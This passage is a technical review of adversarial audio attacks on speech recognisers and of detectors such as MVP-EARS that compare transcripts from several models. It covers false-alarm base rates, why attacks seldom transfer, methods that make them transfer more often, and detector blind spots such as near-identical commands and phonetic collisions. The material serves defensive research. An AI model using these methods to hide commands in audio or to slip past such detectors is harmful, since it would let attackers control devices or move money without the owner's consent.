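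Better models may not solve this on their own. Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, found that leaving out "is" or "are", as in "She happy", raised the error rate for the whole utterance. Larger or better-trained models made fewer errors overall but didn't consistently reduce that effect.

Speakers whose words are transcribed with more errors probably get more false alarms, but not necessarily. In Ginjala and colleagues' results, the larger Qwen3-ASR has an error rate of 2.8% for white speakers and 8.5% for Black speakers, and Whisper large-v3 has 9.4% and 10.2%. The two models' transcripts must therefore differ by 6.6 to 12.2 edits per 100 words for white speakers and by 1.8 to 18.7 for Black speakers. Black speakers get more false alarms if the models mostly make different mistakes, but white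 speakers could get more if the models make the same ones. A defender therefore has to measure disagreement separately for each group, rather than infer it from error rates.

Single-label classifiers have the same problem. *Exploring racial and gender disparities in voice biometrics* tested a 2021 Microsoft service that identified people from non-speech sounds. The service was right 78% of the time for white speakers and 61% for Asian speakers. Two models with the higher accuracy must agree on at least 55% of clips, but two with the lower accuracy may agree on as few as 22%.

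The harm to those affected goes beyond lost time. Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021) report in *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* that recognition failures make African American users feel othered. A security check that keeps flagging the same people's speech would add to that.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose one command in 100,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 99% of attacks with a false alarm rate of only 0.1%. Out of 100,000 commands, it flags the one attack almost certainly and about 100 of the 99,999 honest commands. Only about one alarm in a hundred is real:

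**(0.99 × 0.00001) / (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.0098**

Catching every attack would barely change this. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000, and nothing in the comparisons above suggests that this is achievable. The two independent classifiers, each 95% accurate, would raise at least 9,500 false alarms for each attack.

Whether a false alarm rate of 0.1% is tolerable depends on how the alarms are spread across users. At that rate, someone who gives 20 commands a day would get a false alarm about every 50 days, which is hardly a nuisance. But the average would also be 0.1% if the rate were 0.05% for nine users in ten and 0.55% for the rest. That remaining tenth would get more than half of all the false alarms, about one every nine days each.

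### What to do when the models disagree

Locking an account at every alarm would be unreasonable when a hundred honest people trigger an alarm for each attack. The response has to be mild enough to impose on those hundred people.

Asking the speaker to repeat the command takes a few seconds. If the speaker is a live person whose first recording someone tampered with, the second recording may be unaltered. If the attack comes from a loudspeaker, the attacker can play it again. Repeating helps least for speakers whom the models recognize less accurately, because their accent and grammar will be the same the second time.

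It is usually better for the system to read back what it understood and ask for confirmation. A prompt such as "Unlock the front door?" alerts anyone in the room who didn't give that command, and it also catches ordinary recognition errors. A spoken "yes" is weak protection because an attacker can play a recording of the word. A tap on the owner's phone is harder to fake, but people who get many pointless prompts may start approving them without looking.

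Users would see fewer confirmation prompts if the system compared models only for commands that could do harm, and not for requests such as playing music. If all attacks target the 1% of commands that open doors or move money, one in 1,000 of those commands is an attack, and the same detector would raise about one false alarm for each correct one.

A service that transcribes uploaded recordings may have no speaker to ask, so it would have to pass flagged passages to a human reviewer. A reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each of the hundred or so alarms in the example would need about 50 minutes to find one attack.

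## Why adversarial audio often fails to transfer between speech recognisers

Comparing transcripts from different speech recognisers is worth the false alarms only if attacks rarely transfer between them. In early measurements, they rarely did.

### What the early measurements found

When Carlini and Wagner published their attack in 2018, they listed transfer among their open questions. Attacks on image classifiers often worked on several models, and many researchers considered this a basic property of neural networks. No one knew whether one perturbation could make several speech recognisers output the same chosen sentence.

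Zeng and colleagues tried to make clips that would fool two recognisers at once. They started with clips from CommanderSong, an attack that hides commands in songs. These clips had fooled the recogniser Kaldi. They then ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on the clips to make DeepSpeech transcribe the same command. The resulting clips fooled DeepSpeech but no longer fooled Kaldi. A similar two-step attack failed between DeepSpeech versions 0.1.0 and 0.1.1. Zeng and colleagues also played the original CommanderSong clips to a variant of Kaldi that differed only in how many frames pass for each output of the network. Changing that number from 1 to 3 was enough to stop the attack.

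For a much larger test in their 2020 survey, Abdullah and colleagues trained nine copies of DeepSpeech on the same recordings with the same settings, varying only the random seed, the number from which a computer generates the network's starting weights. They picked 98 recordings that every copy transcribed correctly and used Carlini and Wagner's attack to make a copy transcribe them as one of eleven phrases, such as "open the door" and "transfer money to my account". This produced 17,243 adversarial examples, some with quiet perturbations and some with loud ones. None of them made another copy output the target phrase, and the phrase never appeared among the other copies' ten most probable transcripts.

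The count overstates the evidence, because many of the examples are versions of the same recording with the same target. They include at most 98 × 11 = 1,078 distinct pairs of recording and phrase. Zero successes in 1,078 independent trials would be compatible with a true transfer rate of up to about 0.3%, which would do little harm to a detector. The team also tried a second attack, projected gradient descent, which keeps every change within a fixed limit and can continue until the source model is very confident in the wrong answer. None of those 239,968 examples transferred either.

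The attacks failed even when the source and receiving models had the same random seed. Abdullah and colleagues attribute this to the graphics processors used for training, which do many additions in parallel, in an order that can vary from run to run. Rounding then makes the totals differ very slightly. Over two days of training, these differences grow until the boundaries between possible transcripts are in different places in the two networks. Without that randomness, the two models would be identical and every attack would transfer.

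Some examples transferred when the team made the attacker's job as easy as possible. For each recording, they targeted the transcript that the source model already ranked second most likely, so "Mary had a little lamb" might become "Mary belittled a lamb". When the perturbations were quiet and the source model had low confidence, 6.5% of the examples transferred. With louder perturbations and higher confidence, 40% did. For the third most likely transcript, the transfer rates were 3% and 31%. A high-confidence example lies further past the boundary between two answers, so it can still be on the wrong side of another model's slightly different boundary.

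Attacks are most likely to transfer when their target resembles the original sentence, and these attacks are already hard to detect by comparing transcripts.

### Different architectures, and attacks that only do damage

All of those DeepSpeech copies shared one design. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021) tested transfer between two very different recognisers. DeepSpeech 2 gives every frame a letter, while the Espresso Transformer, like Whisper, produces its transcript one piece at a time. The researchers computed attacks on 100 recordings and measured word error rates against the attacker's phrase and against what the speaker said.

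| Source model | Receiving model | Error against the attacker's phrase | Error against the true sentence | Receiving model's error on ordinary clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech 2 | DeepSpeech 2 | 5.1% | 102.4% | 10.9% |
| Espresso | Espresso | 4.0% | 102.6% | 4.4% |
| DeepSpeech 2 | Espresso | 102.3% | 17.9% | 4.4% |
| Espresso | DeepSpeech 2 | 99.5% | 81.2% | 10.9% |

Each attack made the model it targeted produce almost exactly the attacker's phrase, but none of the phrase appeared in the other model's transcript. Espresso still transcribed most of the true sentence from attacks on DeepSpeech 2, while DeepSpeech 2 produced mostly nonsense from attacks on Espresso. Żelasko and colleagues suggest this is because the attacks on Espresso used larger, and therefore louder, perturbations. A detector that compares the two models' transcripts would catch both kinds of attack.

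Untargeted attacks, which only corrupt the transcript, transfer more easily than targeted attacks, which try to make the recogniser output a chosen sentence. In *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, Olivier and Raj (2022) took a recogniser with two parts, an encoder that turns sound into features and a decoder that writes the text, and made a second recogniser from the encoder alone. An untargeted attack on the encoder-only model ruined the full model's transcripts, with a word error rate of 121%. A targeted attack mostly failed to transfer, even though the two models shared all the encoder's weights. The full model's transcripts had an error rate of 85.8% when measured against the attacker's phrase.

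Even the untargeted attacks were much less effective between recognisers that shared no parts. Attacks on a Transformer encoder raised a recurrent recogniser's error rate to only 14%, from 5% on ordinary speech. Olivier and Raj found far more transfer among models built on wav2vec 2.0, a pretrained base, but the recognisers considered here were trained independently.

More recent work also shows attacks transferring poorly between different designs. In *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026), untargeted attacks on one recogniser that labels each frame raised another's error rate from 2% to as much as 19%, but had no useful effect on a small version of Whisper. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) tested models that remove noise from speech, and found that attacks listeners could not hear had almost no effect on a model with a different architecture, even when its training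 data was similar.

### The case that the attacks were at fault

Around the time of the Abdullah survey, Chen, Zhang and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021). They argue that the earlier attacks failed to transfer because their patterns were fragile and specific to DeepSpeech. If so, an attacker could get them to transfer by making the patterns sturdier, without knowing anything about the receiving model.

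To test this, they ran the same basic attack on DeepSpeech 0.1.0, but required the perturbation to survive random noise and limited it to frequencies between 200 and 4,000 hertz. They tried to hide ten commands, each in a two-second clip of a song, and saved 150 versions of each clip as the attack progressed. Five of the ten commands transferred to at least one other recogniser. For "where is my car", 140 of the 141 versions that fooled DeepSpeech 0.1.0 also fooled DeepSpeech 0.2.0, and 120 fooled Microsoft's commercial speech service. For "turn off the light", none of 92 versions fooled the later DeepSpeech releases, but 87 fooled Microsoft's service.

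That last result is hard to explain if similarity between models matters most, because a later DeepSpeech is presumably more like DeepSpeech 0.1.0 than Microsoft's system is. But the 141 versions all came from one song clip and one run of the attack, so the successes amount to five attacks rather than several hundred.

Chen and colleagues also counted an attack as successful if the command appeared anywhere in DeepSpeech's ten most probable transcripts or the Microsoft service's top five. A detector that compares only final transcripts would have registered fewer matches. This looser criterion can't explain the whole disagreement, however, because the Abdullah survey also checked the top ten and found no matches.

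Loudness probably explains more of it. The signal-to-noise ratios ranged from about 4 to 12 dB. At 5 dB the perturbation has nearly a third of the song's power, whereas Nafez and colleagues allow about one five-hundredth. A perturbation that loud can contain some of the real sound of the command, which any competent recogniser might pick up.

Timing may also help explain why adversarial audio fails to transfer. A frame-by-frame recogniser can output "weather" even when the letters are spread over much more time, or squeezed into much less, than a speaker would take. Chen and colleagues looked at which frames DeepSpeech had assigned to each letter. In attacks on one- and two-second clips, the spacing was close to that of synthetic speech, but in four-second clips the word lasted about twice as long as normal. Two-second clips also gave the best results. A second recogniser that relies on words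 having a natural duration might not recognise the stretched version, though Chen and colleagues left this to future work.

The two teams also disagree about why CommanderSong's clips fooled iFlytek, a Chinese commercial service, but not DeepSpeech. Abdullah and colleagues suspect that iFlytek had further trained the same Kaldi model that the attackers used. Chen and colleagues credit the random noise CommanderSong adds to make the attack more robust. Nobody outside iFlytek could check the first explanation, and both could be true.

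Even on the reading most favourable to the attacker, half of the commands in Chen and colleagues' test did not transfer, and those that did needed loud perturbations. The attacks used in the DeepSpeech tests produced no audio that transferred, but other attacks can produce audio that does.

### Why gradients matter

Nafez and colleagues set out a simple calculation for speech recognisers that gives a first idea of when an attack will transfer. It starts with the gradient, a list of numbers, one for each sample in the recording, that measure how quickly the model's loss changes as that sample changes. In an untargeted attack, the attacker wants to raise the loss for the correct transcript.

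If the total size of the perturbation can't exceed a small amount ε, the best choice is to push the recording along the source model's gradient. Let u be that direction, scaled to length 1, so that the perturbation is εu. Let g be the receiving model's gradient on the same recording, |g| its length, and θ the angle between g and u. For small perturbations:

**rise in the receiving model's loss ≈ ε (g · u) = ε |g| cos θ**

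The inner product g · u multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. It is large when the directions match and zero when they are at right angles. When it is zero, the perturbation has, to a first approximation, no effect on the receiving model's output.

Suppose a recording has only two samples and the source model's gradient is (3, 4). The gradient has length 5, so the unit vector u is (0.6, 0.8). A perturbation of size ε = 0.1 along u raises the source model's loss by 0.5. The table shows its effect on various receiving models.

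| Receiving model's gradient | Length | cos θ | Change in its loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 5 | 1 | +0.5 |
| (5, 0) | 5 | 0.6 | +0.3 |
| (4, −3) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, −5) | 5 | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| (10, 0) | 10 | 0.6 | +0.6 |

The model in the fourth row gets slightly better at transcribing the recording. The last row shows that the size of the gradient also matters. That model's gradient points in the same direction as (5, 0) but is twice as long, so the attack hurts it more than it hurts the source model. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) identifies both conditions, the alignment of the two gradients and the size of the receiving model's gradient, and links the second to that model's complexity.

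Gradient length may also explain why transfer is often stronger in one direction than in the other. The angle between two models' gradients on the same recording is the same whichever model is the source, but the gradients' lengths can differ. *Hearing the Unspoken* reports a similar asymmetry, in which attacks on wav2vec 2.0 produced about twice as many errors as attacks on HuBERT. The paper suggests a different explanation, that wav2vec's training gives it patterns that other models are more likely to share.

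Real recordings have far more than two samples, so two recognisers' gradients are very unlikely to align by chance. One second of audio has 16,000, and the cosine of the angle between two random directions in that many dimensions is typically about 1/√16,000, or 0.008. If two recognisers had completely unrelated gradients of equal length, an attack on one would therefore have less than 1% as much effect on the other. To compensate, the attacker would need to make the perturbation about 126 times larger, or 42 dB louder. A perturbation that was 30 dB quieter than the speech would then be 12 dB louder than it. Recognisers that learned the same language from similar recordings should be better aligned than chance, but their gradients could still point in very different directions.

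In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to lower the loss measured against the target sentence, so the perturbation points the other way and the same formula gives the decrease. The approximation is much less reliable here. Carlini and Wagner compared moving along a single gradient direction with moving towards a finished adversarial example. The gradient direction lowered the loss faster at first, but the improvement stopped long before the recogniser produced the target phrase. They attribute this to the MFCC calculation and the many recurrent steps, which make the output respond very unevenly to changes in the input.

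A successful targeted attack takes hundreds or thousands of small steps, recalculating the source model's gradient after each one, so its path depends on the shape of that model's loss. For the clip to transfer, most of those steps would also have to lower the receiving model's loss, and the final loss would have to be low enough for it to output the target sentence. An untargeted attack only has to push the receiving model off the correct transcript, which fits the finding that untargeted attacks transfer more easily than targeted ones.

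### Taking a small recogniser apart

The gradient account doesn't explain why recognisers would be less well aligned than image classifiers. *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues, 2022) looked for the cause with an ablation study, which removes or replaces one part of a system at a time.

They first tried this on DeepSpeech, but transfer stayed at 0% whatever they changed. They therefore built a recogniser simple enough for some attacks to transfer. It had about 250,000 adjustable weights, compared with tens of millions in a real one, and recognised only the spoken digits from one to nine in one-second clips. Otherwise it worked like DeepSpeech, with MFCC features, a recurrent layer and an output of one letter per frame.

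The team trained five copies with identical settings, including the random seed. They then altered clips that all five recognised correctly, trying to turn each digit into every other one. Each attack ran for 500 steps. They saved a version every 50 steps and kept only those for which the source model was more than 99% confident in the wrong digit. This produced 4,050 adversarial examples, which they tested on the other four copies. An example counted as transferring only if the other model output the digit the attack was aiming for.

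For each variant, they changed one thing, trained five new copies and repeated the attacks. The agreement column shows how often the copies gave the same answer on ordinary inputs.

| Version | Accuracy | Agreement | Targeted transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control: nine spoken digits | 95% | 92% | 42% |
| Learned layers in place of MFCC | 95% | 94% | 60% |
| Convolutional layer in place of the recurrent one | 94% | 91% | 88% |
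| One label for the whole clip | not given | not given | 99% |
| 30 words instead of nine | 92% | 87% | 19% |
| Sequences of four digits | 95% | 86% | 4% |
| Images of digits instead of audio | 93% | 92% | 19% |

Replacing hand-designed MFCC features with learned ones raised transfer from 42% to 60%. This is somewhat surprising, because the five control copies, which use MFCCs, all calculate exactly the same features and so have more in common. Abdullah and colleagues think that MFCCs smooth out fine detail and leave the attack less to exploit. They note that transfer without MFCCs fell from 65% after 50 steps to 57% after 500, while transfer with MFCCs stayed level. The fall may mean that the perturbation became more closely fitted to the source model. Their explanation is plausible, but the test doesn't separate smoothing from the other effects of changing the features.

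A recurrent layer passes information from each frame to the next, so a change to one frame can affect how the network processes everything after it. A convolutional layer processes only a short stretch of frames at a time. When the team replaced the recurrent layer with a convolutional one that had about the same number of weights, transfer more than doubled to 88%. Their recurrent layer was the simplest kind, and they expect the more elaborate kinds in full-size recognisers to lower transfer further.

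**The type of output** affects how often attacks transfer. The control model outputs a letter for every frame, and nearly all of them must be correct for the attack to succeed. If the target is "cat" and the receiving model transcribes the first few frames as "h", the output is "hat" and the attack fails. When the model gave one label for the whole clip, only one output had to be correct, and 99% of attacks transferred. A detector that compared two single-label models would therefore miss nearly every targeted attack.

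Transfer fell 23 points, to 19%, when the vocabulary grew from nine possible words to 30. The copies also agreed less often on ordinary clips, 87% of the time instead of 92%, but the team reasonably doubts that this five-point change could explain the drop in transfer. With more possible words, there are more wrong answers that a slightly misdirected attack can land on.

Joining four digits into one clip reduced transfer the most. The attack had to change the whole sequence, and only 4% of examples transferred. That is close to the 3% expected if each digit transferred independently at the control rate of 42% (0.42⁴). At the same rate per word, about two attacks in a million would transfer for a 15-word sentence, which Abdullah and colleagues give as a typical length in English. Words in a real sentence don't transfer independently, so this figure only illustrates how quickly transfer becomes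 less likely as length increases.

Longer outputs also make ordinary transcripts harder to match. A detector that required identical transcripts from two of these small models would catch 58% of the targeted attacks on single digits and 96% of those on four-digit sequences. But the models' agreement on ordinary clips fell from 92% to 86%, so false alarms would rise from about 8% to 14%.

### Is it the sound or the system?

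The last row of the table reports a test of whether sound itself resists transfer. The team took images of handwritten digits, 128 pixels on each side, and laid the rows of pixels end to end in a line of 16,384 numbers, about as long as a one-second recording. They trained the speech recogniser on these lines as though they were audio. 19% of attacks transferred, less than half the rate for speech.

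For comparison, they also trained copies of an ordinary image classifier, of the same size, on a standard set of handwritten digits. Every attack transferred, even though the copies were slightly less accurate than the speech models and agreed with one another less often. Images can therefore give a transfer rate of 100% or 19%, depending on the system that processes them. The low rates in speech recognition seem to come from how recognisers work rather than from anything special about sound. The 19% is harder to interpret, because pixels that were neighbours in the picture end up far apart in the line, and MFCC features were not designed for such data.

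### What small models can show about large ones

These percentages are not a reliable guide to commercial recognisers. The ablation can show that a component affects transfer in a small model, but it can't show that the same component brings transfer to zero in a large one. To check one case, the team trained several full-size recognisers without any recurrent layer, using a design called wav2letter and 1,000 hours of read speech. Transfer between them was still zero, although removing the recurrent layer had raised it to 88% in the small model. Size, vocabulary and sentence length were evidently enough by themselves to prevent transfer.

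The experiment changed one thing at a time, so it also doesn't show how the changes combine. The attack set no hard limit on the perturbation's loudness, so the rates might be lower for attacks that had to stay inaudible.

Abdullah and colleagues noted that the features that hinder transfer also make recognisers more accurate, and predicted that real recognisers would keep both the features and the protection. Two of the features have since become less common. Whisper, for example, has no recurrent layer and uses mel-band energies directly, without converting them to MFCCs. It still outputs long sequences from a large vocabulary, and those were the changes that lowered transfer most in the small model. The prediction has held up worst where the models share a pretrained base or the attacker computes the attack on several models at once.

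### Attacks that fit one recording too closely

The ablation tested for causes of low transfer in the recogniser, but several later papers look for the cause in the attack, as Chen and colleagues did. *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) suggests that adversarial examples overfit, meaning that they depend on details of the source model's design and features that other models don't have. It adds that recognisers differ from each other more than image classifiers do, so they are less likely to share these details.

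In *Time Shuffle* (AAAI 2026), Deng, Ye and colleagues argue that attacks overfit to the particular recording as well. They first cut ordinary audio clips into three pieces, shuffled them and gave the result to keyword-recognition models. The models lost little accuracy, with one falling from 95.5% to 88% and another from 99.7% to 98%. Speech recognisers need words in the right order, so for these they shuffled the sound only within each phoneme, the smallest unit of speech. They describe the result as unintelligible to people, but a wav2vec recogniser still got about 80% of the words right, compared with 98% before.

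Models therefore seem to rely mainly on very short cues, and to have more of them than they need. Deng and colleagues also used SHAP, which estimates how much each part of an input contributed to the output. For a clip of the word "bird", a keyword model relied mostly on the opening consonants and the vowel. When the clip was shuffled, the model relied more on the vowel and the final "d", and still identified the word. An ordinary attack may spoil only the cues that the source model uses in that recording. Another model, or the same model on a rearranged clip, can use other cues.

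Their attack tries to spoil more of the cues. At every step it calculates the gradient for the altered clip, makes three shuffled copies, and adds a third of the gradient from each:

**combined gradient = gradient for the clip + ⅓ × (sum of the gradients for three shuffled copies)**

The shuffled copies steer the attacker towards changes that damage a short cue wherever it occurs, because these help the attack on every copy, while changes that depend on the original order of the sounds help little on the shuffled ones. In terms of the earlier calculation, the attacker is looking for a direction that more models' gradients share.

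The table compares the version of this attack that shuffles within phonemes with the basic attack it builds on. All the attacks are untargeted. For speaker models, the score is how similar the altered clip's voice appears to the original's, so a lower score means a more successful attack.

| Model | Measure | Ordinary clips | Basic attack | With shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec (source) | Word error rate | 2.0% | 143.8% | 169.7% |
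| Conformer | Word error rate | 2.0% | 12.4% | 24.5% |
| CRDNN | Word error rate | 2.9% | 15.8% | 26.3% |
| BC-ResNet (source) | Keywords wrong | 4.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Wav2KWS | Keywords wrong | 13.7% | 43.0% | 56.1% |
| KWT | Keywords wrong | 0.3% | 50.3% | 58.6% |
| HuBERT (source) | Voice similarity | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| ECAPA-TDNN | Voice similarity | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| ResNet | Voice similarity | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.61 |

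Shuffling nearly doubled the errors on the Conformer, so overfitting must explain part of the low transfer. Shuffling has a smaller advantage over other recent attacks. One of them did better on the CRDNN model, with an error rate of 30.2%, and adding shuffling to another almost eliminated that attack's effect, even on the source model. Deng and colleagues report that, averaged over several attacks, shuffling increased transfer by about 23% for recognisers, 15% for speaker models and 6% for keyword models.

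Even the improved attack left a large gap in error rate between the source recogniser and the others. Of the wav2vec and Conformer transcripts, one had about 170 errors per 100 spoken words and the other had 25, so the two must differ by at least 145 edits per 100 words, which any sensible threshold would flag. The margin is much smaller for the keyword models, because an attack on one made the others wrong more than half the time.

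## Detecting attacks by comparing transcripts from several recognisers

If attacks on one recogniser rarely work on another, comparing the recognisers' transcripts should expose most attacks. The best-documented detector of this type is MVP-EARS, which Zeng and colleagues described in December 2018 and expanded in 2019. MVP stands for multiversion programming, also called N-version programming.

### From transcripts to a decision

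MVP-EARS processes each clip in four steps:

1. The protected model and the checking models all transcribe the clip at the same time.
2. A phonetic encoder replaces each word with a code for its pronunciation.
3. For each checking model, the detector calculates how similar its encoded transcript is to the protected model's, on a scale from 0 to 1.
4. A threshold or a trained classifier turns the scores into a decision.

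The detector never compares the checking models with each other, so three checking models give three scores.

Transcripts are encoded phonetically because recognisers can write the same sounds as different words. In Zeng and colleagues' conference slides, "pear" and "pair" get a similarity of 1. The team doesn't name its encoder, but Metaphone, a common one from 1990, illustrates the principle. It keeps most consonants, merges similar ones such as D and T, and drops vowels except at the start of a word, so "pear" and "pair" both become PR.

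For the third step, the team chose Jaro-Winkler similarity, which statisticians developed for matching names across records. The Jaro part is:

**J = ⅓ × (m/a + m/b + (m − t)/m)**

Here a and b are the lengths of the two strings, and m is the number of matching characters. Two characters match if they are identical and their positions differ by at most half the length of the longer string, rounded down, minus one. The number t is half the count of matching characters that appear in a different order in the two strings. If no characters match, J is zero.

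Winkler's addition rewards strings that start the same way, where p is the number of identical characters at the start, up to four:

**similarity = J + 0.1 × p × (1 − J)**

### A worked example

In Zeng and colleagues' example, the speaker says "I wish you wouldn't", and an attacker has altered the clip so that DeepSpeech 0.1.0 transcribes it as "A sight for sore eyes". Google's and Amazon's recognisers transcribe the clip correctly. DeepSpeech 0.1.1 outputs "I wish you live", which is wrong but does not resemble the attacker's phrase.

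In Metaphone, with the spaces removed, the true sentence becomes IWXYWLTNT, where X stands for "sh". The attacker's phrase becomes ASTFRSREYS. The strings have nine and ten characters, so matching characters can be at most four places apart. Both strings contain a Y, but the two are five places apart. The only match is a T, seventh in one string and third in the other. With m = 1 and t = 0:

**J = ⅓ × (1/9 + 1/10 + 1) ≈ 0.40**

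The strings start with different letters, so there is no bonus and the similarity stays at 0.40. The table adds three comparisons calculated the same way. In the last two, the protected model transcribed the sentence correctly.

| Protected model's transcript | Checking model's transcript | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| A sight for sore eyes | I wish you wouldn't | 0.40 |
| A sight for sore eyes | I wish you live | 0.42 |
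| I wish you wouldn't | I wish you live | 0.88 |
| I wish you wouldn't | I wish you wouldn't | 1.00 |

Another encoder would give somewhat different numbers, but the gap between 0.42 and 0.88 is wide enough for a threshold. Even unrelated sentences score well above zero, because a single matching letter brings J above a third. This helps explain why the team's test thresholds, from 0.82 to 0.88, look so high.

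### What the team tested

Zeng and colleagues made DeepSpeech 0.1.0 the protected model because Carlini and Wagner had written their white-box attack for it. The checking models were DeepSpeech 0.1.1, Google Cloud Speech and Amazon Transcribe.

The 2,400 ordinary clips came from the "clean" part of LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings. Another 2,400 clips were attacks, all of which fooled the protected model. Of these, 1,800 were white-box attacks. Carlini and Wagner supplied 990, and the team made the rest with the same method, taking an average of 18 minutes each. The other 600 were black-box attacks, which used a genetic algorithm to try random changes and keep the ones that worked best. These took 90 minutes each, altered the audio more, and could make the recogniser output only two words.

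The team used a support vector machine, a classifier that finds the boundary leaving the widest gap between two groups of points. Each clip was a point whose coordinates were its similarity scores. They trained the classifier on four fifths of the clips and tested it on the remaining fifth, then repeated this with a different fifth held out each time until every clip had been tested.

| Checking models | Accuracy | False alarm rate | Attacks missed |
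|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech 0.1.1 | 99.56% | 0.38% | 0.50% |
| Google | 98.92% | 1.71% | 0.46% |
| Amazon | 99.71% | 0.25% | 0.34% |
| DeepSpeech 0.1.1 and Google | 99.75% | 0.29% | 0.21% |
| DeepSpeech 0.1.1 and Amazon | 99.86% | 0.08% | 0.21% |
| Google and Amazon | 99.82% | 0.08% | 0.29% |
| All three | 99.88% | 0.04% | 0.21% |

With all three checking models, the detector raised one false alarm and missed five attacks on 4,800 clips. Adding checking models reduced false alarms more than it reduced misses. With Google's model alone, the detector raised 41 false alarms, and adding the other two models removed 40 of them.

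DeepSpeech 0.1.1 was a better checking model than Google's recogniser, even though it has the same architecture as the protected model, another version of DeepSpeech. The two DeepSpeech versions agreed more often on ordinary speech, and the attacks were too closely fitted to one version to work on the other. Zeng and colleagues conclude that defenders needn't worry much about how similar their models are, but this is true only of attacks fitted this closely to one model. When Chen and colleagues made more robust attacks on the same DeepSpeech version in 2021, nearly all the clips for one command also fooled a later release.

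Detection accuracy fell below 80% when the checking model was Kaldi, which is less accurate. That is worse than it sounds, because half of the clips were attacks, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have scored 50%.

### How much the similarity measure matters

The team compared six ways of scoring similarity: Jaro-Winkler and two other measures, each with and without phonetic encoding. Jaro-Winkler with phonetic encoding performed best, but usually by only one or two clips out of 960.

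Phonetic encoding made a large difference in one case, when the Jaccard index was used with Google and Amazon as the checking models. The index divides the number of words two transcripts share by the number of distinct words across both, so a near miss counts as a mismatch. It raised false alarms on 38 of 480 ordinary clips without encoding and on three with it.

Encoding can also hide differences that matter. Metaphone encodes both "pay Dan" and "pay Tina" as PTN, so their similarity is 1 and the detector would miss an attack that replaced one name with the other. An encoder that kept vowels would avoid this collision, but it would also count more of the recognisers' ordinary mishearings as disagreements.

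### Attacks the detector had not seen

A trained classifier might detect only the kinds of attack in its training data. To test this, Zeng and colleagues set thresholds using only ordinary clips, with a false alarm rate just under 5%, and then ran all 2,400 attacks through the detector.

| Checking model | Threshold | False alarm rate | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech 0.1.1 | 0.88 | 4.13% | 0 of 2,400 |
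| Google | 0.82 | 4.75% | 4 of 2,400 |
| Amazon | 0.85 | 3.92% | 2 of 2,400 |

This version needs no examples of attacks, which helps because a defender seldom has any. However, it raises nearly three times as many false alarms as the trained classifier with Google, and more than ten times as many with the other two. In the 2018 version, the team instead chose the threshold that maximised the sum of the detection rate and the share of ordinary clips passed. That rule treats one percentage point of missed attacks as equal to one point of false alarms, which makes little sense when almost all the audio is ordinary.

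The team also took detectors that use several checking models, trained them on one type of attack, and tested them on the other. With all three checking models, the detector trained on white-box attacks missed four of the 600 black-box attacks, and the one trained on black-box attacks caught all 1,800 white-box attacks.

These are good results, but the two types of attack give the detector much the same input. Both make DeepSpeech 0.1.0 output the attacker's phrase and leave the other recognisers' transcripts largely unchanged. The classifier receives only similarity scores, which don't show how the attacker computed the perturbation. A harder test would use attacks designed to fool the checking models too.

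### Would the false alarm rate hold up in use?

One false alarm in 2,400 clips is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.2%. If one command in 100,000 were an attack, even the measured rate of 0.04% would produce about 42 false alarms for every real attack. The test clips were also about as easy to transcribe as speech gets. Accents, whispering and background voices would make the recognisers disagree more often.

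Zeng and colleagues tested untargeted attacks by adding noise to 118 recordings of American speakers from Common Voice, a public collection. The signal-to-noise ratio was −6 dB, which means the noise was about four times as powerful as the speech. People could still recognise the words, but the recogniser's word error rate rose above 80%. With thresholds set for a 5% false alarm rate, the detector flagged more than 90% of the noisy clips, whichever checking model it used.

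The team counts this as success against untargeted attacks. But the noise wasn't fitted to a particular model, so the clips are closer to ordinary speech in a very loud place. In such a place, a voice assistant with this detector would flag more than nine in ten legitimate commands. This might be acceptable when the transcript is mostly wrong anyway, but the operator couldn't treat those alarms as evidence of an attack. The test also doesn't show how the detector would handle a quiet perturbation optimised to ruin transcripts.

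### The cost of a second recogniser

DeepSpeech 0.1.0 took an average of 8.8 seconds to transcribe a clip. Running DeepSpeech 0.1.1 alongside it added 0.065 seconds, or 0.74%. Comparing the transcripts and classifying the score took a few millionths of a second. Zeng and colleagues call the overhead negligible.

The second recogniser added little delay because the two ran in parallel on a machine with two graphics cards. But it still has to process all the audio, so two similar models need about twice the computing power of one. A phone or a cheap smart speaker may not have that spare capacity.

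Using another company's recogniser as a checking model saves local computing, but Amazon's service returned transcripts so slowly that the team recommends running good recognisers locally instead. An outside service also receives everything the user says, and its owner can update the model without warning, which could change the false alarm rate.

A defender could save most of the computing by checking only commands that could do harm. The defender would have to keep the recording until the protected model had produced its transcript, and the checking model would then add its full running time to the delay.

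### When the spoken words resemble the command

The detector can also fail when the attack doesn't transfer at all, for example when it changes "turn the alarm on" to "turn the alarm off". In Metaphone, where a zero stands for "th", the two transcripts are TRN0ALRMOF and TRN0ALRMON. Nine of the ten characters match, so J is 0.93, and the shared opening raises the similarity to 0.96, well above all three thresholds in the tests.

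Winkler's bonus makes this weakness slightly worse, since many commands differ only in their last word. A defender could avoid the problem by comparing what the two transcripts would make the system do. "On" and "off" lead to different actions, so the system could stop even though the transcripts are nearly identical. This would work for a voice assistant with a fixed set of actions, but not for general transcription.

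Zeng and colleagues point out that earlier attack papers claimed an attacker could hide any command in any recording. Against their detector, the attacker needs a recording that already sounds like the command. This is less of an obstacle when the attacker supplies the audio. Someone making an online video can write a suitable line into the script, but someone tampering with a live call has to work with whatever the caller says.

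### Simulating attacks that transfer

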